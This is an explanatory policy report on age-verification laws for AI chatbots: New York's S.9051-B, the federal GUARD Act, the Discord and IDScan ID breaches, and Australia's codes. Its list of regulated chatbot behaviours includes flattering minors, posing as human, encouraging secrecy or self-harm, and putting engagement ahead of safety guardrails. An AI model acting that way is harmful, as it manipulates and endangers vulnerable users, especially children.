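The state legislature passed the bill, S.9051-B, in early June. The Assembly vote was unanimous, despite what Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* called significant opposition from tech and business groups. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez developed the bill with Attorney General Letitia James and Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*. Common Sense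 Media, the nonprofit that tested ChatGPT for Teens, helped shape the rules that OpenAI will have to follow.

### Which chatbots the law covers

New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) covers any generative AI system that people use in ordinary language, by typing or speaking, and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". The law calls such a system a "covered AI companion", even if people don't use it as a companion. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all fit the definition, whatever the user asks about.

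The law exempts customer service bots, systems that a business uses internally, and tools for efficiency, research or technical help that can't answer on other subjects. Homework help isn't on the list. A tutor that can discuss only maths might count as "technical assistance", but the tutoring tools in New York City's high school pilots may well fall under the law. That would make little practical difference, because a company that knows all its users are pupils can leave out the restricted features without checking anyone's age.

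The law applies only while the user is physically in New York. Someone who lives in New Jersey and works in New York could have one version of a chatbot at home and another at work. A company has to work out where its users are as well as how old they are, unless it applies New York's rules everywhere.

The attorney general can sue a company for up to $25,000 per violation and can ask a court to make it destroy unlawfully obtained data, along with any algorithm trained on that data.

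### The twelve unsafe features

The law lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features", which fall roughly into four groups.

| Group | What a chatbot may not do with a minor |
|---|---|
| Posing as a person | Suggest that it is a human, living or feeling character, real or fictional; deceive minors about being a machine |
| Forming a bond | Claim a personal or professional relationship or a position of authority; offer personal opinions or emotional appeals; flatter; raise the user's emotions unprompted; use health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours before; simulate companionship in other ways that the attorney general specifies |
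| Leading the user into harm | Promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse; produce sexually explicit material; encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help |
| Holding attention | Put engagement ahead of its own safety guardrails |

Some of these are features no responsible company would want to offer to anybody, but others are ordinary parts of a chatbot. A 15-year-old studying *Romeo and Juliet* apparently can't have it answer as Juliet, since that would suggest a fictional character who is human and has emotions. If the same pupil asks which of two opening paragraphs is better, answering "I prefer the second" could count as a personal opinion, which the law bars even when the user asks for one.

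Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data protection, told the Associated Press that several categories are broadly worded or undefined. She asks in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The attorney general can clarify some of this by regulation. Until then, companies have to worry about flattery in particular, because they can't simply switch it off and a model may produce it when nobody at the company intended it.

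The memory rule can apply before 12 hours have passed. If a 15-year-old mentions panic attacks at four o'clock and starts a new session at five, the chatbot may not use what the child wrote in the first session. Hochul said at the signing that chatbots could no longer keep sensitive information about a minor's health, but the law restricts only the use of that information, so the company may still store the conversation. The rule also has no exception for safety. To detect that a child was getting worse over a week, a chatbot would have to use the restricted information, although lawmakers surely didn't want it to ignore the signs.

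### Why the company has to check

A company may offer the twelve features to a New Yorker only if it has no actual knowledge that the user is a minor and has used an approved method to determine that the user is not one. The first condition alone would have made the law work like COPPA, under which an operator that never asks users' ages has no duty to find out. The second condition reverses the incentive, because a company that never asks may not offer the features to any New Yorker.

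Most state laws on companion chatbots protect minors only where the operator "knows or has reason to believe" that the user is under 18, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild. If a 15-year-old signs up as a 19-year-old and then writes about middle school for a week, the company and the state could argue under those laws about when the company had reason to believe the user was a child. In New York, the company has to withhold the features starting with the first message. This also applies to people who use ChatGPT or Gemini without signing in, among whom children would otherwise be the hardest to identify.

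The law protects a "covered minor", which it defines as a user the operator *knows* to be a minor. A company would have a weak argument if it claimed that any check satisfied the law so long as it left the company unaware that a user was a minor, because the company must use an approved method.

### What happens to the evidence of age

The law sets minimum standards for age checks that apply until the state's detailed rules are in force. The method must reasonably guard against circumvention and retain little information. Self-declaration counts only when users say they are minors, so ticking a box is no longer enough to show that a user is an adult. The company must offer more than one method, and at least one must either work without a government ID or keep the user anonymous to the company.

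Because of that "or", a company could offer an ID upload alongside a face scan that it runs itself, which needs no ID but isn't anonymous. It could also rely on ID alone if one of its methods went through an outside firm that passed on only the result of the age check. An adult who doesn't want to show a face or a document may have no suitable method.

A separate rule on deletion has no end date. The company may use information collected for an age check only for that check, and must delete it immediately after the attempt unless state or federal law requires keeping it. OpenAI now stores the birth date or age estimate that Persona sends it and gives no deadline for deleting it. For New Yorkers, it will presumably have to delete that information and keep only the result of the check. The rule would not clearly cover the conversations that OpenAI analyses to predict age, because it collected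 those to run the chatbot.

### Error limits borrowed from social media

The approved methods come from another New York law, the Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act of 2024. That law bars social media platforms from showing under-18s personalised feeds, or notifying them between midnight and 6 a.m., without a parent's consent. The chatbot law doesn't let parents unlock the twelve features. James published the final SAFE for Kids rules on 28 July 2026, and they take effect on 25 January 2027. The chatbot law's own minimum standards will therefore probably apply for only 24 days, though the text is unclear on whether they continue until James also writes rules for chatbots.

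The SAFE for Kids rules allow estimation, inference and verification, as ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026) explains, but an accredited outside body must test and certify each method every year. According to Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect*, the share of children a method mistakes for adults may not exceed 0.1% up to age 7, 1% at ages 8 to 13, 2% at 14 and 15, 8% at 16 and 15% at 17. The method must also detect at least 98% of attempts to get round it.

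For a service with equal numbers of users at each age from 13 to 17, those limits average 5.6%. The 12% reported for OpenAI's age prediction is more than double that, though it may be out of date. Under the overlapping bell curves assumed earlier for ChatGPT, tightening the cutoff to miss only 5.6% of minors would wrongly restrict about 11% of adults.

New York sets no limit on how often age checks may mistake adults for minors. Winecoff (2026), of the Georgetown institute KGI, objects that this encourages companies to choose methods that turn adults away. *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice, What Can Policymakers Learn* recommends capping both kinds of error and requiring companies, as a baseline, to offer a choice of several methods. The rules generally don't require that choice, and on that point the chatbot law's 24-day standards are stricter than the rules that follow them.

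Adults get some protection. A platform that uses government ID must generally offer a way to avoid it, and anyone can appeal a wrong result. If every method the platform offers gives an inconclusive result, it may presume that the user is an adult unless it knows otherwise. Inconclusive results don't count towards the limits on mistaking minors for adults, so a platform could send borderline users from one method to the next without doing worse against those limits. This would wrongly restrict fewer adults, but more adults would show their face or a document.

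An age check can reveal a good deal about a person even without an ID. *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January* (Vielkind, 2026) describes a check from the company Verifymy that needs only an email address. It looks for earlier uses of the address, for instance with a mortgage lender, credit card company or utility. This should work well for a 40-year-old, but an 18-year-old with no such accounts will probably need another method.

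According to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*, an operator must also keep a record for at least five years that it tried an age-check method on a user, along with the method that succeeded, the date and the result. The chatbot law's exception for legal duties seems to allow this. If the record-keeping rules carry over to chatbots, a company would delete the 40-year-old's selfie at once but keep a note until the 2030s that they had passed a face scan on a certain date. The note would be much less useful to a thief than the selfie.

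### What a company can do

The simplest way to comply is to drop the twelve features for everybody, because a company that doesn't offer them doesn't need to check anyone's age. New York already has a law that applies to users of every age, so operators don't need to know how old their users are. Since 5 November 2025, operators of AI companions have had to look for signs of suicidal thoughts, direct the user to crisis services and regularly remind people that they are using an AI, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*.

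Dropping every feature on the list would make some chatbots less useful to adults. A chatbot that gives recipes would hardly change, but a general assistant would lose its memory of personal matters between sessions, its role play and its opinions, and Character.AI would lose its whole purpose.

A company could also divide the list. For example, it could stop the chatbot from encouraging secrecy with any user, and ask for proof of age only from people who want it to remember their health problems. The 40-year-old who wants recipes would never have to prove their age. The law permits this arrangement, which looks like the least intrusive one that still gives adults the full product.

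A company that wants to offer adults every chatbot feature has to estimate or verify their ages. OpenAI already estimates users' ages, but it starts people who say they are adults in the adult version and looks for mistakes later. New York requires companies to determine age first, so a new account would have to start in a reduced version until OpenAI had enough evidence that the user was an adult, or until the user passed a quicker check. Verifying everyone's ID would be more reliable, but it would burden every adult who wanted the restricted features.

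A company that bars minors is still subject to this requirement. Anthropic allows only adults to use Claude and disables accounts that appear to belong to minors, but a rule in the terms of service isn't an age check. Anthropic would still seem to need an approved method of checking age before offering any of the twelve features to a New Yorker.

### The federal GUARD Act

Congress has considered a harsher rule, the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in October 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved a rewritten version by 22 votes to 0 on 30 April 2026. That version, U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026), would ban AI companions for under-18s and wouldn't let parents make exceptions.

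The bill defines a companion more narrowly than New York does. The chatbot must simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction. It must also show lasting affection for the user, exchange messages about the user's emotional disclosures, or keep up a persona that claims to be a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity. Character.AI's characters plainly qualify. ChatGPT might qualify when a teenager confides in it but not when one uses it only for algebra, and a company can't easily tell in advance how a teenager will use it.

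Everyone who uses a companion would need an account. On the day the Act took effect, companies would have to freeze existing companion accounts until their owners proved they were adults. They would then have to repeat the checks periodically. Companies could check age using a government ID, age information from a bank, phone or app store account that is based on a verified ID, or any other commercially reasonable method.

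| | New York's law | GUARD Act, committee version |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots with an age limit | Nearly all that hold a conversation | Those that simulate a relationship or emotional interaction |
| What minors lose | Twelve kinds of feature | The whole companion |
| Whose age the company must check | Anyone who gets those features | Every companion user, repeatedly |
| Alternative to government ID | Required under the state's rules | Allowed |
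| Information from the check | Delete immediately, with a legal exception | Keep no longer than reasonably necessary |
| Maximum civil penalty | $25,000 per violation | $250,000 per violation |

The bill also sets fines of up to $250,000 per offence for making a chatbot available while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or pushes them towards suicide or violence. This provision covers all general-purpose chatbots. The bill would leave in place state laws that protect users at least as well, so New York's would probably remain in force.

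In May the GUARD Act was waiting for a vote of the full Senate, according to the law firm Covington. *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (Birnbaum, 2026) reported that in August the Senate Commerce Committee approved a rival package, which would have AI companies create "family accounts" through which parents manage their children's use of chatbots. By mid-November, senators were trying to attach a different Hawley bill, which would let more victims of abuse sue platforms, to the annual defence bill, according to *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026). This Congress ends in early January, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses.

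### The case for mandatory checks

Supporters of both measures talk mostly about the children who died. At the signing, Hochul shared a letter from a California mother whose 16-year-old son had told a chatbot, but not his parents, that he intended to harm himself. According to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, she said minors would lose access to chatbots that "pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends". Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill with Gonzalez, said "we cannot look New York parents in the eyes any longer" and tell them lawmakers are not taking their children's safety seriously.

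Sacha Haworth of The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, praised the bill because officials and advocates "who put kids first" wrote it, rather than the industry. More than 20 organisations and over 300 mental health practitioners in New York endorsed the bill. Hawley told the committee that whether AI strengthens families is "a choice, not an inevitability", according to IAPP's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*.

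The argument for checking the 40-year-old is practical, since none of this directly justifies it. If a limit applies only to children who admit their age, others can avoid it by lying, and companies have shown little eagerness to find them. When Common Sense Media's testers told ChatGPT that they were 13, their accounts stayed in the adult version. A penalty of $25,000 per violation gives companies a much stronger reason to act.

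### Objections from privacy groups and industry

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argues that "there's no such thing as 'safe' age verification". Opposing the GUARD Act, it warns that stores of IDs and face images attract hackers, as the theft of ID photos from Discord shows, and that every conversation could end up linked to a verified identity. EFF says activists, undocumented people, transgender people and survivors of abuse often avoid services that make them identify themselves, and would lose access. It adds that only the largest companies can afford the checks. Repeating the checks increases the privacy risks, because a company must either keep the evidence or collect it again.

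EFF wrote about the bill as introduced, which would have checked the users of every chatbot. The committee's version checks only users of companion chatbots, so a teenager is less likely to lose a search engine's AI answers. New York's law also addresses several of the complaints. It lets minors keep using the chatbot, forbids using the evidence of age for anything else, requires its deletion, and relies on rules that provide for appeals and a method without ID. The claim that a check must record who someone is is also overstated, since software can estimate age from a face without learning a name.

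EFF's point about anonymity is harder to answer. People ask chatbots about abortions, debts and violent partners, and some will hold back if they have to show their face first, even to a separate company that promises to delete the image. Adults can avoid the check by accepting the reduced version of the chatbot, but those who most want it to remember a difficult history are also likely to have the most to lose if they are identified.

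The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, objects for different reasons. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that lawmakers are copying social media measures that don't work, including age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans. Ambrose warns that nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety could become a patchwork of rules that is hard to follow and does little for children, and prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

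New York's list could be seen as targeted safeguards, since it doesn't restrict homework help and focuses on behaviour that parents described to the Senate. Parental controls have worked poorly so far, as Common Sense Media's tests of ChatGPT showed, and they don't protect a child whose parents never set them up. Ambrose's complaint about the patchwork of state laws is stronger. A company with users in both California and New York has to assess risks to children and submit to independent audits under California's law, and also prevent the particular outputs that New York prohibits.

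### Does the First Amendment allow it?

The First Amendment protects adults' right to read lawful material, and requiring proof of age can deter them from doing so. In June 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that a trade association for the adult industry had challenged. The law requires age verification on commercial websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors.

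Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for six justices, reasoned that children have no constitutional right to material that is obscene by the standards for minors. A state may therefore keep it from them, and may ask for proof of age to do so, as a shop would. The Court considered the burden on adults incidental, so it applied intermediate scrutiny, which a law passes if it serves an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Justice Elena Kagan and two other dissenters wanted strict scrutiny, under which a state must show that no less restrictive measure would work as well, though Kagan thought the Texas law might pass that test too.

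*Paxton* gives New York a strong precedent for restricting sexually explicit chats, although a general-purpose chatbot is very different from a website that is one-third pornography. It gives much less support for restricting most of the list. Flattery, personal opinions and pretending to be Juliet aren't obscene for anyone, so the first step of Thomas's reasoning doesn't apply to them. In 2011 the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, holding that a state can't create new categories of speech that are unprotected only for children. A court that followed that ruling would probably apply strict scrutiny and ask whether parental controls could achieve the same goal. In 2004 the Court kept a federal law on online pornography from taking effect, partly because home filters might work as well.

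The GUARD Act seems to have been drafted with strict scrutiny in mind, because it declares that protecting children from AI companions is "a compelling governmental interest", a phrase from that test. New York can argue that it regulates the design of a product, not speech. In May 2025 a federal judge hearing Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI declined, at that early stage, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. But New York defines most of its "design features" by what the chatbot generates, so its restrictions on them look much like rules about content. And even if a chatbot has no right to speak, the adults who use it may have a right to read what it produces.

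The law contains a severability clause, which keeps the rest in force if a court strikes down one part. Judges could remove the ban on personal opinions and keep the one on sexually explicit material, and companies would then need to check the ages of fewer adults.

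## The theft of ID photos from Discord

EFF cites the theft of ID photos from Discord as a warning against the GUARD Act. Discord is a chat service popular with people who play video games, and it reports more than 200 million users a month. In September 2025, hackers got into the system Discord uses to handle customer complaints. Discord says they may have taken photos of government IDs belonging to about 70,000 people, who had sent them in to appeal a decision about their age.

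### How Discord came to hold the IDs

Discord locks people out if it receives a report that they are below the minimum age for their country. On an old help page, Discord told locked-out users to photograph themselves holding a photo ID and a piece of paper with their full username, then send the picture to its Trust & Safety team through a web form. The picture showed the user's face, legal name, birth date and username together. The minimum age is usually 13, so a 14-year-old reported as 12 would have had to send the same picture.

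In 2025 Discord also began checking whether some users were adults, partly because of a new British law. Users could scan their face with software from k-ID, a company that runs age checks for other services, or submit an ID. Discord said it deleted each ID scan once the check was complete, according to Biometric Update's *Over-retention of age verification data has predictable result in Discord breach*.

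Appeals followed a different route. Tony Allen's Age Check Certification Scheme audits age-check companies and had certified k-ID. After the theft, Allen wrote in *Discord Security Incident* (2025) that complaints, possibly about failed age checks, had not gone back to k-ID and that a customer service contractor had apparently handled them. According to EFF's *Discord Voluntarily Pushes Mandatory Age Verification Despite Recent Data Breach* (2026), these complaints went through Discord's general ticketing system, which support staff use to track every kind of request. So an adult who complained that the software had mistaken them for a child could move from a process that deleted IDs to one that kept them.

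### The break-in

The hackers got in through a compromised device at a vendor and had access between 20 and 22 September, according to Discord's *Notice of Data Incident* (2025), a letter to victims filed in Massachusetts. Discord discovered on 25 September that the hackers had reached users' data. The hackers say they then negotiated privately with the company for a week, asking for $5 million and later $3.5 million, until Discord broke off contact. When Discord first announced the theft in early October, it mentioned only "a small number" of ID images. Within days it put the number at about 70,000, according to Cyber Daily's *Discord updates breach disclosure, government IDs of tens of thousands compromised* (2025).

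The hackers claimed to have taken far more, telling reporters that they had 8.4 million support tickets from 5.5 million users, including about 521,000 tickets about age verification, according to BleepingComputer's *Hackers claim Discord breach exposed data of 5.5 million users* (2025). BleepingComputer could not verify this, and Discord said the numbers circulating were incorrect and part of an extortion attempt. The hackers' and Discord's figures don't necessarily conflict, because a ticket about age verification may not contain an ID. But the hackers were demanding a ransom, so they had a reason to overstate the theft, while Discord had a reason to understate it. The hackers also admitted that they didn't know how many IDs they had.

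They also posted users' data on the messaging app Telegram, and a source confirmed that the data was genuine, according to 404 Media's *The Discord Hack is Every User's Worst Nightmare*.

Discord and its contractor disagreed about where the break-in happened. In its *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025), Discord said the hackers had breached 5CA, a customer support firm that had used the photos to review appeals, and not Discord itself. In its *Holding statement regarding Security Incident*, 5CA replied that nobody had hacked its systems and that it doesn't handle government IDs for any client. It blamed "human error" by one employee, from whom the hackers obtained the information they needed to enter its client's ticketing system.

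The two accounts agree that the photos were in Discord's own ticketing system and that the access of one support worker at another company was enough to open it. They conflict over whether 5CA's staff reviewed IDs, which matters less for the design.

Discord cut off the contractor, told the police and data protection regulators, and offered victims 12 months of credit monitoring. The UK regulator began making enquiries (Hersey, 2025, *5CA latest to deny involvement in Discord govt ID data breach*). Discord said in its letter that it had found no evidence of misuse that might harm the recipient, but a fraudster could use a photo of a licence for years.

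### Why the IDs were still there

The hackers said they had access for 58 hours. So many photos could not have arrived in that time, and it's very unlikely that all 70,000 appeals were still waiting for an answer. Discord must have kept a large share of the documents after deciding the appeals. BleepingComputer asked why but got no answer to that question. Biometric Update pointed out that the authorities behind the age-check laws neither required nor recommended storing IDs.

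How long a company keeps ID photos greatly affects how many can be stolen. Suppose the 70,000 photos had arrived evenly over a year, at about 190 a day. If Discord had deleted each one within seven days, as Persona does for OpenAI, hackers with 58 hours of access would have found fewer than 2,000.

A company has reason to keep some record of an age check, because a user may appeal again or a regulator may ask how the company decided. But a note of the date, the method and the result, like the one New York's social media rules require, would be enough for both.

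### Discord's second attempt

In February 2026 Discord announced that it would give every account worldwide settings suited to teenagers unless it could tell that the user was an adult. Users immediately brought up the theft. Discord amended its announcement the next day to explain that most people would never have to upload an ID, Fortune (2026) reported.

Appeals were again the weak point, because Discord still planned to ask for ID from users who disputed an age assessment, according to Ars Technica's *Fury over Discord's age checks explodes after shady Persona test in UK* (2026). Its head of product policy said the company deleted those IDs quickly, "in most cases, immediately after age confirmation." But Discord had also posted, and then removed, a notice that some British users' information would go to Persona, which would keep it for up to seven days. That is a short time, but it is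 longer than the company had suggested when it asked people to trust it about deletion.

On 24 February Discord postponed the global launch. Its chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, admitted in *Getting Global Age Assurance Right* that asking users to take the company's word "isn't realistic". Discord dropped Persona after the British test. It also said that any partner estimating age from faces must do so entirely on the user's device. EFF, which had given Discord a mock award for the earlier breach, objected that the company was adopting checks where no law required them. Vishnevskiy argued that by moving early, Discord could show regulators a way to check age without collecting users' identities.

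Discord launched the system globally in late September 2026. It sorts users into age groups using signals such as how long an account has existed and what kinds of servers (group chat communities) the user has joined. Discord says more than 90% of users won't have to confirm their age and that it doesn't look at their messages, whereas OpenAI's age prediction uses the topics people discuss. The servers a user joins can still reveal private information, such as an illness, although Discord says no single server decides a user's age group.

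If the system fails to recognise that a user is an adult, they can now use a credit card instead of showing an ID or their face. The payment company Stripe checks the card and keeps its last four digits, which Discord never sees.

### A larger theft from a verification company

Discord lost IDs that it had handled outside its age-check system, but a company that specialises in checking documents can lose them too. On 1 September 2026 the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that a dark web marketplace was selling access to more than 153 million scans of American and Canadian driving licences. Three days later IDScan, an identity verification firm, posted a notice saying that hackers may have copied data that its customers stored in its cloud. *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the page included an instruction to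 search engines not to list it. *IDScan confirms breach after 170M identity documents put up for sale* (McConvey, 2026) gives a total of 170 million documents of all kinds.

The IDScan breach is good evidence that large collections of IDs attract thieves, and an age check that collects IDs creates another such collection. Techdirt's *Hackers Had A Live Feed Of Every ID This Verification Company Scanned* (2026) goes too far in treating the breach as proof of what critics of age checks had long predicted, on the grounds that "age" verification always ends up as identity verification. IDScan verifies identity, which is a broader business than checking age, and it hasn't said how many people the breach affected or how many of them were proving their age.

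### What an ID check can cost

Age verification can harm privacy in at least five ways, which critics often treat as one. The evidence for some of these harms is much better than for others.

The two breaches above make theft the best documented risk. Nobody has established how much fraud followed, so the harm to a typical victim is uncertain. Children face the risk of theft too. When the FTC said in February that it would tolerate some collection of children's data for age checks, EFF's David Greene objected that this collection "poses the very threats that COPPA is designed to address", as quoted by the privacy group EPIC (2026).

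Linking a person's legal identity to what they say online is a separate harm. Thieves apparently took far more documents from IDScan than from Discord, but a licence scan alone doesn't reveal what its owner has written online. According to Discord's letter, hackers may have reached users' ID photos along with their usernames, IP addresses and messages to support staff. Anyone with that data can match a pseudonym to a real name and then look for what the person has posted publicly under that pseudonym.

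Reuse means that a company or government uses the data for something other than checking age. The evidence here mostly concerns what companies could do. Discord's users noticed that Persona's privacy policy allows it to collect personal data from "third party databases, government records, and other publicly available sources", according to MediaPost's *Discord Ditches Age-Verification Partner Following User Backlash*. Fortune reported that exposed Persona files showed checks of faces against watchlists. Banks routinely screen new customers this way, so the files don't prove that anybody screened Discord's users, but they do show that a company hired to check ages may have tools for much more. Discord says its vendors may use the data only to determine age, but users can't see whether the vendors comply.

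EFF also warns that people who fear someone could trace their words to an ID will speak differently or not at all. This is plausible, but EFF doesn't measure the effect, and what people decided not to say is hard to count. The anger at Discord shows that many users distrust age checks, but the users who complained had not gone silent. Tens of thousands of others had sent an ID to get an account back.

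Finally, age checks that require ID exclude people who have none. *Who Lacks ID in America Today* (Rothschild, Novey and Hanmer, 2024) used a survey of 2,386 adult citizens to estimate that nearly 2.6 million adult citizens have no government photo ID. That is just over 1% of adult citizens, so the estimate is rough and probably rests on a few dozen respondents.

People sometimes confuse that figure with a larger one in the same University of Maryland report, the nearly 21 million adult citizens who have no *current* driving licence because theirs has expired or they never had one. Some of them have a passport or another card. The Center for Democracy and Civic Engagement's *Who Couldn't Verify Their Citizenship and Identity* also puts the number without a licence or state ID showing their current name and address at 34.5 million. That figure matters for voting, but it overstates the problem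 for age checks, since a licence with an old address still has the right birth date.

ID checks burden some groups more than others. In the 2023 survey, 18% of Black adult citizens had no driver's licence at all, compared with 5% of white ones. The share was 23% among people earning under $30,000 a year and 20% among disabled people. Letting people prove their age with a credit card helps some of those without a licence, but presumably fewer of the poorest.

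### Why linking could cost more with a chatbot

The hackers got what Discord users had told support staff, but not their conversations with each other. A theft of IDs together with chatbot conversations would be considerably worse. People ask chatbots about symptoms, debts, divorces and things they may have done wrong, often at length and in the first person. Doctors and lawyers each hear some of this and have a professional duty to keep it confidential. A chatbot account can hold all of it, along with things the user has told nobody else, and the company generally doesn't owe the same duty.

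It also concerns other people. A 40-year-old who asks how to help a suicidal friend has written down the friend's troubles without the friend's consent.

How much an age check adds to this risk depends on the user. An adult who pays for a chatbot by card under their own name is identifiable without one, so the check adds a face or a birth date to what a thief could find. Somebody who signed up with a throwaway email address, or who doesn't sign in, may have no link to their legal name until the check creates it. The check adds the most risk for these users, some of whom probably chose anonymity because of what they wanted to ask.

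Storing IDs and conversations at different companies makes the worst outcome, the theft of both, less likely. A thief who broke into OpenAI alone would not find the IDs that users had sent to Persona, but might find the birth dates that Persona had passed on.

### Checks by a separate company

The age-check industry has responded to the Discord theft by saying that Discord checked ages the wrong way. Iain Corby, of the Age Verification Providers Association, told an FTC workshop in January 2026 that age verification essentially means proving your age without disclosing your identity. He described "double blind" checks, in which the website can't identify the user and the age-check company can't identify the website, and said independent auditors certify providers' privacy and security (Corby, 2026). Allen similarly says that k-ID never stores ID documents. k-ID is a client of his scheme,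 but nothing in the accounts of the theft contradicts him.

This answer is a good one for some of the five costs and barely touches others.

| Cost | What a separate company that deletes promptly protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Documents it has already deleted | Documents that arrive while a thief is inside |
| Linking | The website never learns the user's name | The two companies may share an identifier that connects their records |
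| Reuse | Nobody can reuse a deleted image | Whatever the company does, or copies, before deletion |
| Silence | Reassures users who believe the promise | Users who don't |
| Exclusion | Nothing | Everyone without an accepted document |

Deleting documents quickly gives less protection against a thief who has continuing access. In the earlier illustration, 22.5 million ChatGPT users verified their age over a year, and a vendor that deleted documents after seven days held those of about 430,000 users at a time. A thief who broke in once could copy that many, but one with a live feed for a year, which Techdirt says IDScan's hackers had, could copy the documents of nearly all 22.5 million. Checks that run on the user's own phone avoid this because the image never reaches a vendor, and Corby says that software can read ID documents this way as well as faces. Cryptographic proofs of age, such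 as the one behind the European Union's app, also aim to reduce linking.

Face scans reduce the need for documents but don't remove it. In Corby's figures, face estimation placed 99.3% of 13- to 17-year-olds under 21. To be that sure of stopping minors, a service has to ask everyone who looks under 21 for other proof of age. That includes many adults aged 18 to 20, the age group least likely to have a licence.

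k-ID's audit covered only k-ID, but users who appealed the result of an age check submitted their documents elsewhere. A commenter defending the age-check companies under Biometric Update's article acknowledges this gap. The commenter argues that the rule against storing personal data should apply to appeals as well as to the first check, and suggests that regulators might require an outside company to handle both, so that the platform never sees the evidence.

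## Australia's national age checks

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required social media companies to take "reasonable steps" to stop children under 16 from having accounts. Australia was the first country to set such a limit, and the law is the most ambitious test so far of compulsory age assurance. In March 2026, a second set of rules extended age checks to AI companions and other chatbots that can produce sexual, violent or self-harm material. The eSafety Commissioner enforces both.

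### Two age limits

The social media limit applies to accounts, so a 15-year-old can still watch videos without signing in. In the limit's first three months, the commissioner focused on ten platforms: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. A court can fine a company up to A$49.5 million (about US$35 million) for systematically failing to keep under-16s out, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026).

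The chatbot rules are in the Age-Restricted Material Codes, which protect everyone under 18. Industry bodies drafted the codes, which became binding when the commissioner registered them in 2025. According to eSafety's *Frequently asked questions about access to online porn and other adult content*, the codes for chatbots, social media and pornography sites took effect on 9 March 2026, while search engines had until 27 June to check the ages of logged-in users and app stores had until 9 September to check the ages of people downloading adult apps. A company that disobeys an order to comply faces the same maximum penalty of A$49.5 million, but children face no penalty.

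A 17-year-old in Sydney may therefore have an Instagram account but not a sexually explicit conversation with an AI companion.

### What a chatbot provider must do

eSafety's *Codes and Standards* (2025), the regulator's guidance for companies, defines an AI companion feature by what it is designed for and what it can produce. It simulates a personal relationship through human-like conversation, and it can generate pornography or other restricted material. This definition covers companions inside social media and messaging services. Standalone AI services fall under a parallel category, which includes any service that can generate such material, whether or not it acts as a companion.

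Providers must assess how likely Australian children are to generate each kind of restricted material. The result decides whether they have to check ages.

| Risk the provider finds | What follows |
|---|---|
| High (Tier 1) | Check age before giving access to the material |
| Moderate (Tier 2) | Check age, or build in safety settings by default |
| Low (Tier 3) | No compulsory age check |
| "Immaterial", meaning very unlikely | The service falls outside both categories |

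The commissioner's office considers that even general-purpose chatbots that prohibit such material typically carry some risk, because people get round the safeguards. So OpenAI couldn't rely on its terms of service alone, but a company that filters well enough can avoid checking anyone's age. As in New York, the cheapest way to comply is to make the product safer for everybody.

The Australian codes cover much less of what a companion chatbot does than New York's rules. New York restricts flattery, emotional appeals and claims to be human, while Australia's tiers are based only on the risk of explicit, violent or self-harm material. The codes don't require an age check for a chatbot that tells a 14-year-old it loves them, as long as it reliably avoids such material. They do require companion chatbots to offer crisis and mental health information.

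A provider that must check ages can match a user to a photo ID, estimate age from a face, check a credit card, accept a digital identity wallet, ask a parent, use AI to estimate age from other data, or rely on a check by another company. A stated birth date alone is not enough. The provider may wait to check until someone asks for restricted material, so people who never ask for it don't have to prove their age. The guidance also allows a provider to infer that a user is an adult from information it already has, such as how long the account has existed.

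The Online Safety Act bars social media platforms from making government ID the only way to prove age. No such ban covers chatbots, but the commissioner's guidance for them says an ID-only check would "likely not satisfy" the codes' fairness requirement, which is a strong warning but not a law. The guidance also covers appeals, where Discord's system had failed. It says a company shouldn't demand ID from someone who disputes a result unless it offers a reasonable alternative.

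The codes don't require providers to verify anybody's real identity. eSafety doesn't expect companies to keep personal information as a record of individual checks, whereas New York's social media rules require companies to keep a record for at least five years. The Act's additional privacy provisions for age checks cover social media users but not chatbot users, who have only Australia's general privacy law. Chatbot users need the additional protection more, considering what people tell chatbots.

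Australia also sets no minimum accuracy for age checks. Providers choose their own error thresholds and must be able to justify them, whereas New York caps the share of children a method may miss at each age.

### The 2025 technology trial

Before the limits began, the government sponsored the Age Assurance Technology Trial (2025) to test whether age-check tools worked. It covered 48 providers and every main method, from ID checks to parental consent, according to Biometric Update. Tony Allen's Age Check Certification Scheme, the auditor that had certified k-ID, produced the trial's report with a government department.

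The trial team relied on self-reported information from companies, test results the companies submitted, and interviews. The published test reports include a disclaimer that the team did not independently verify every claim in full. The trial is therefore good evidence that working products exist, but weaker evidence of how often they fail on real teenagers.

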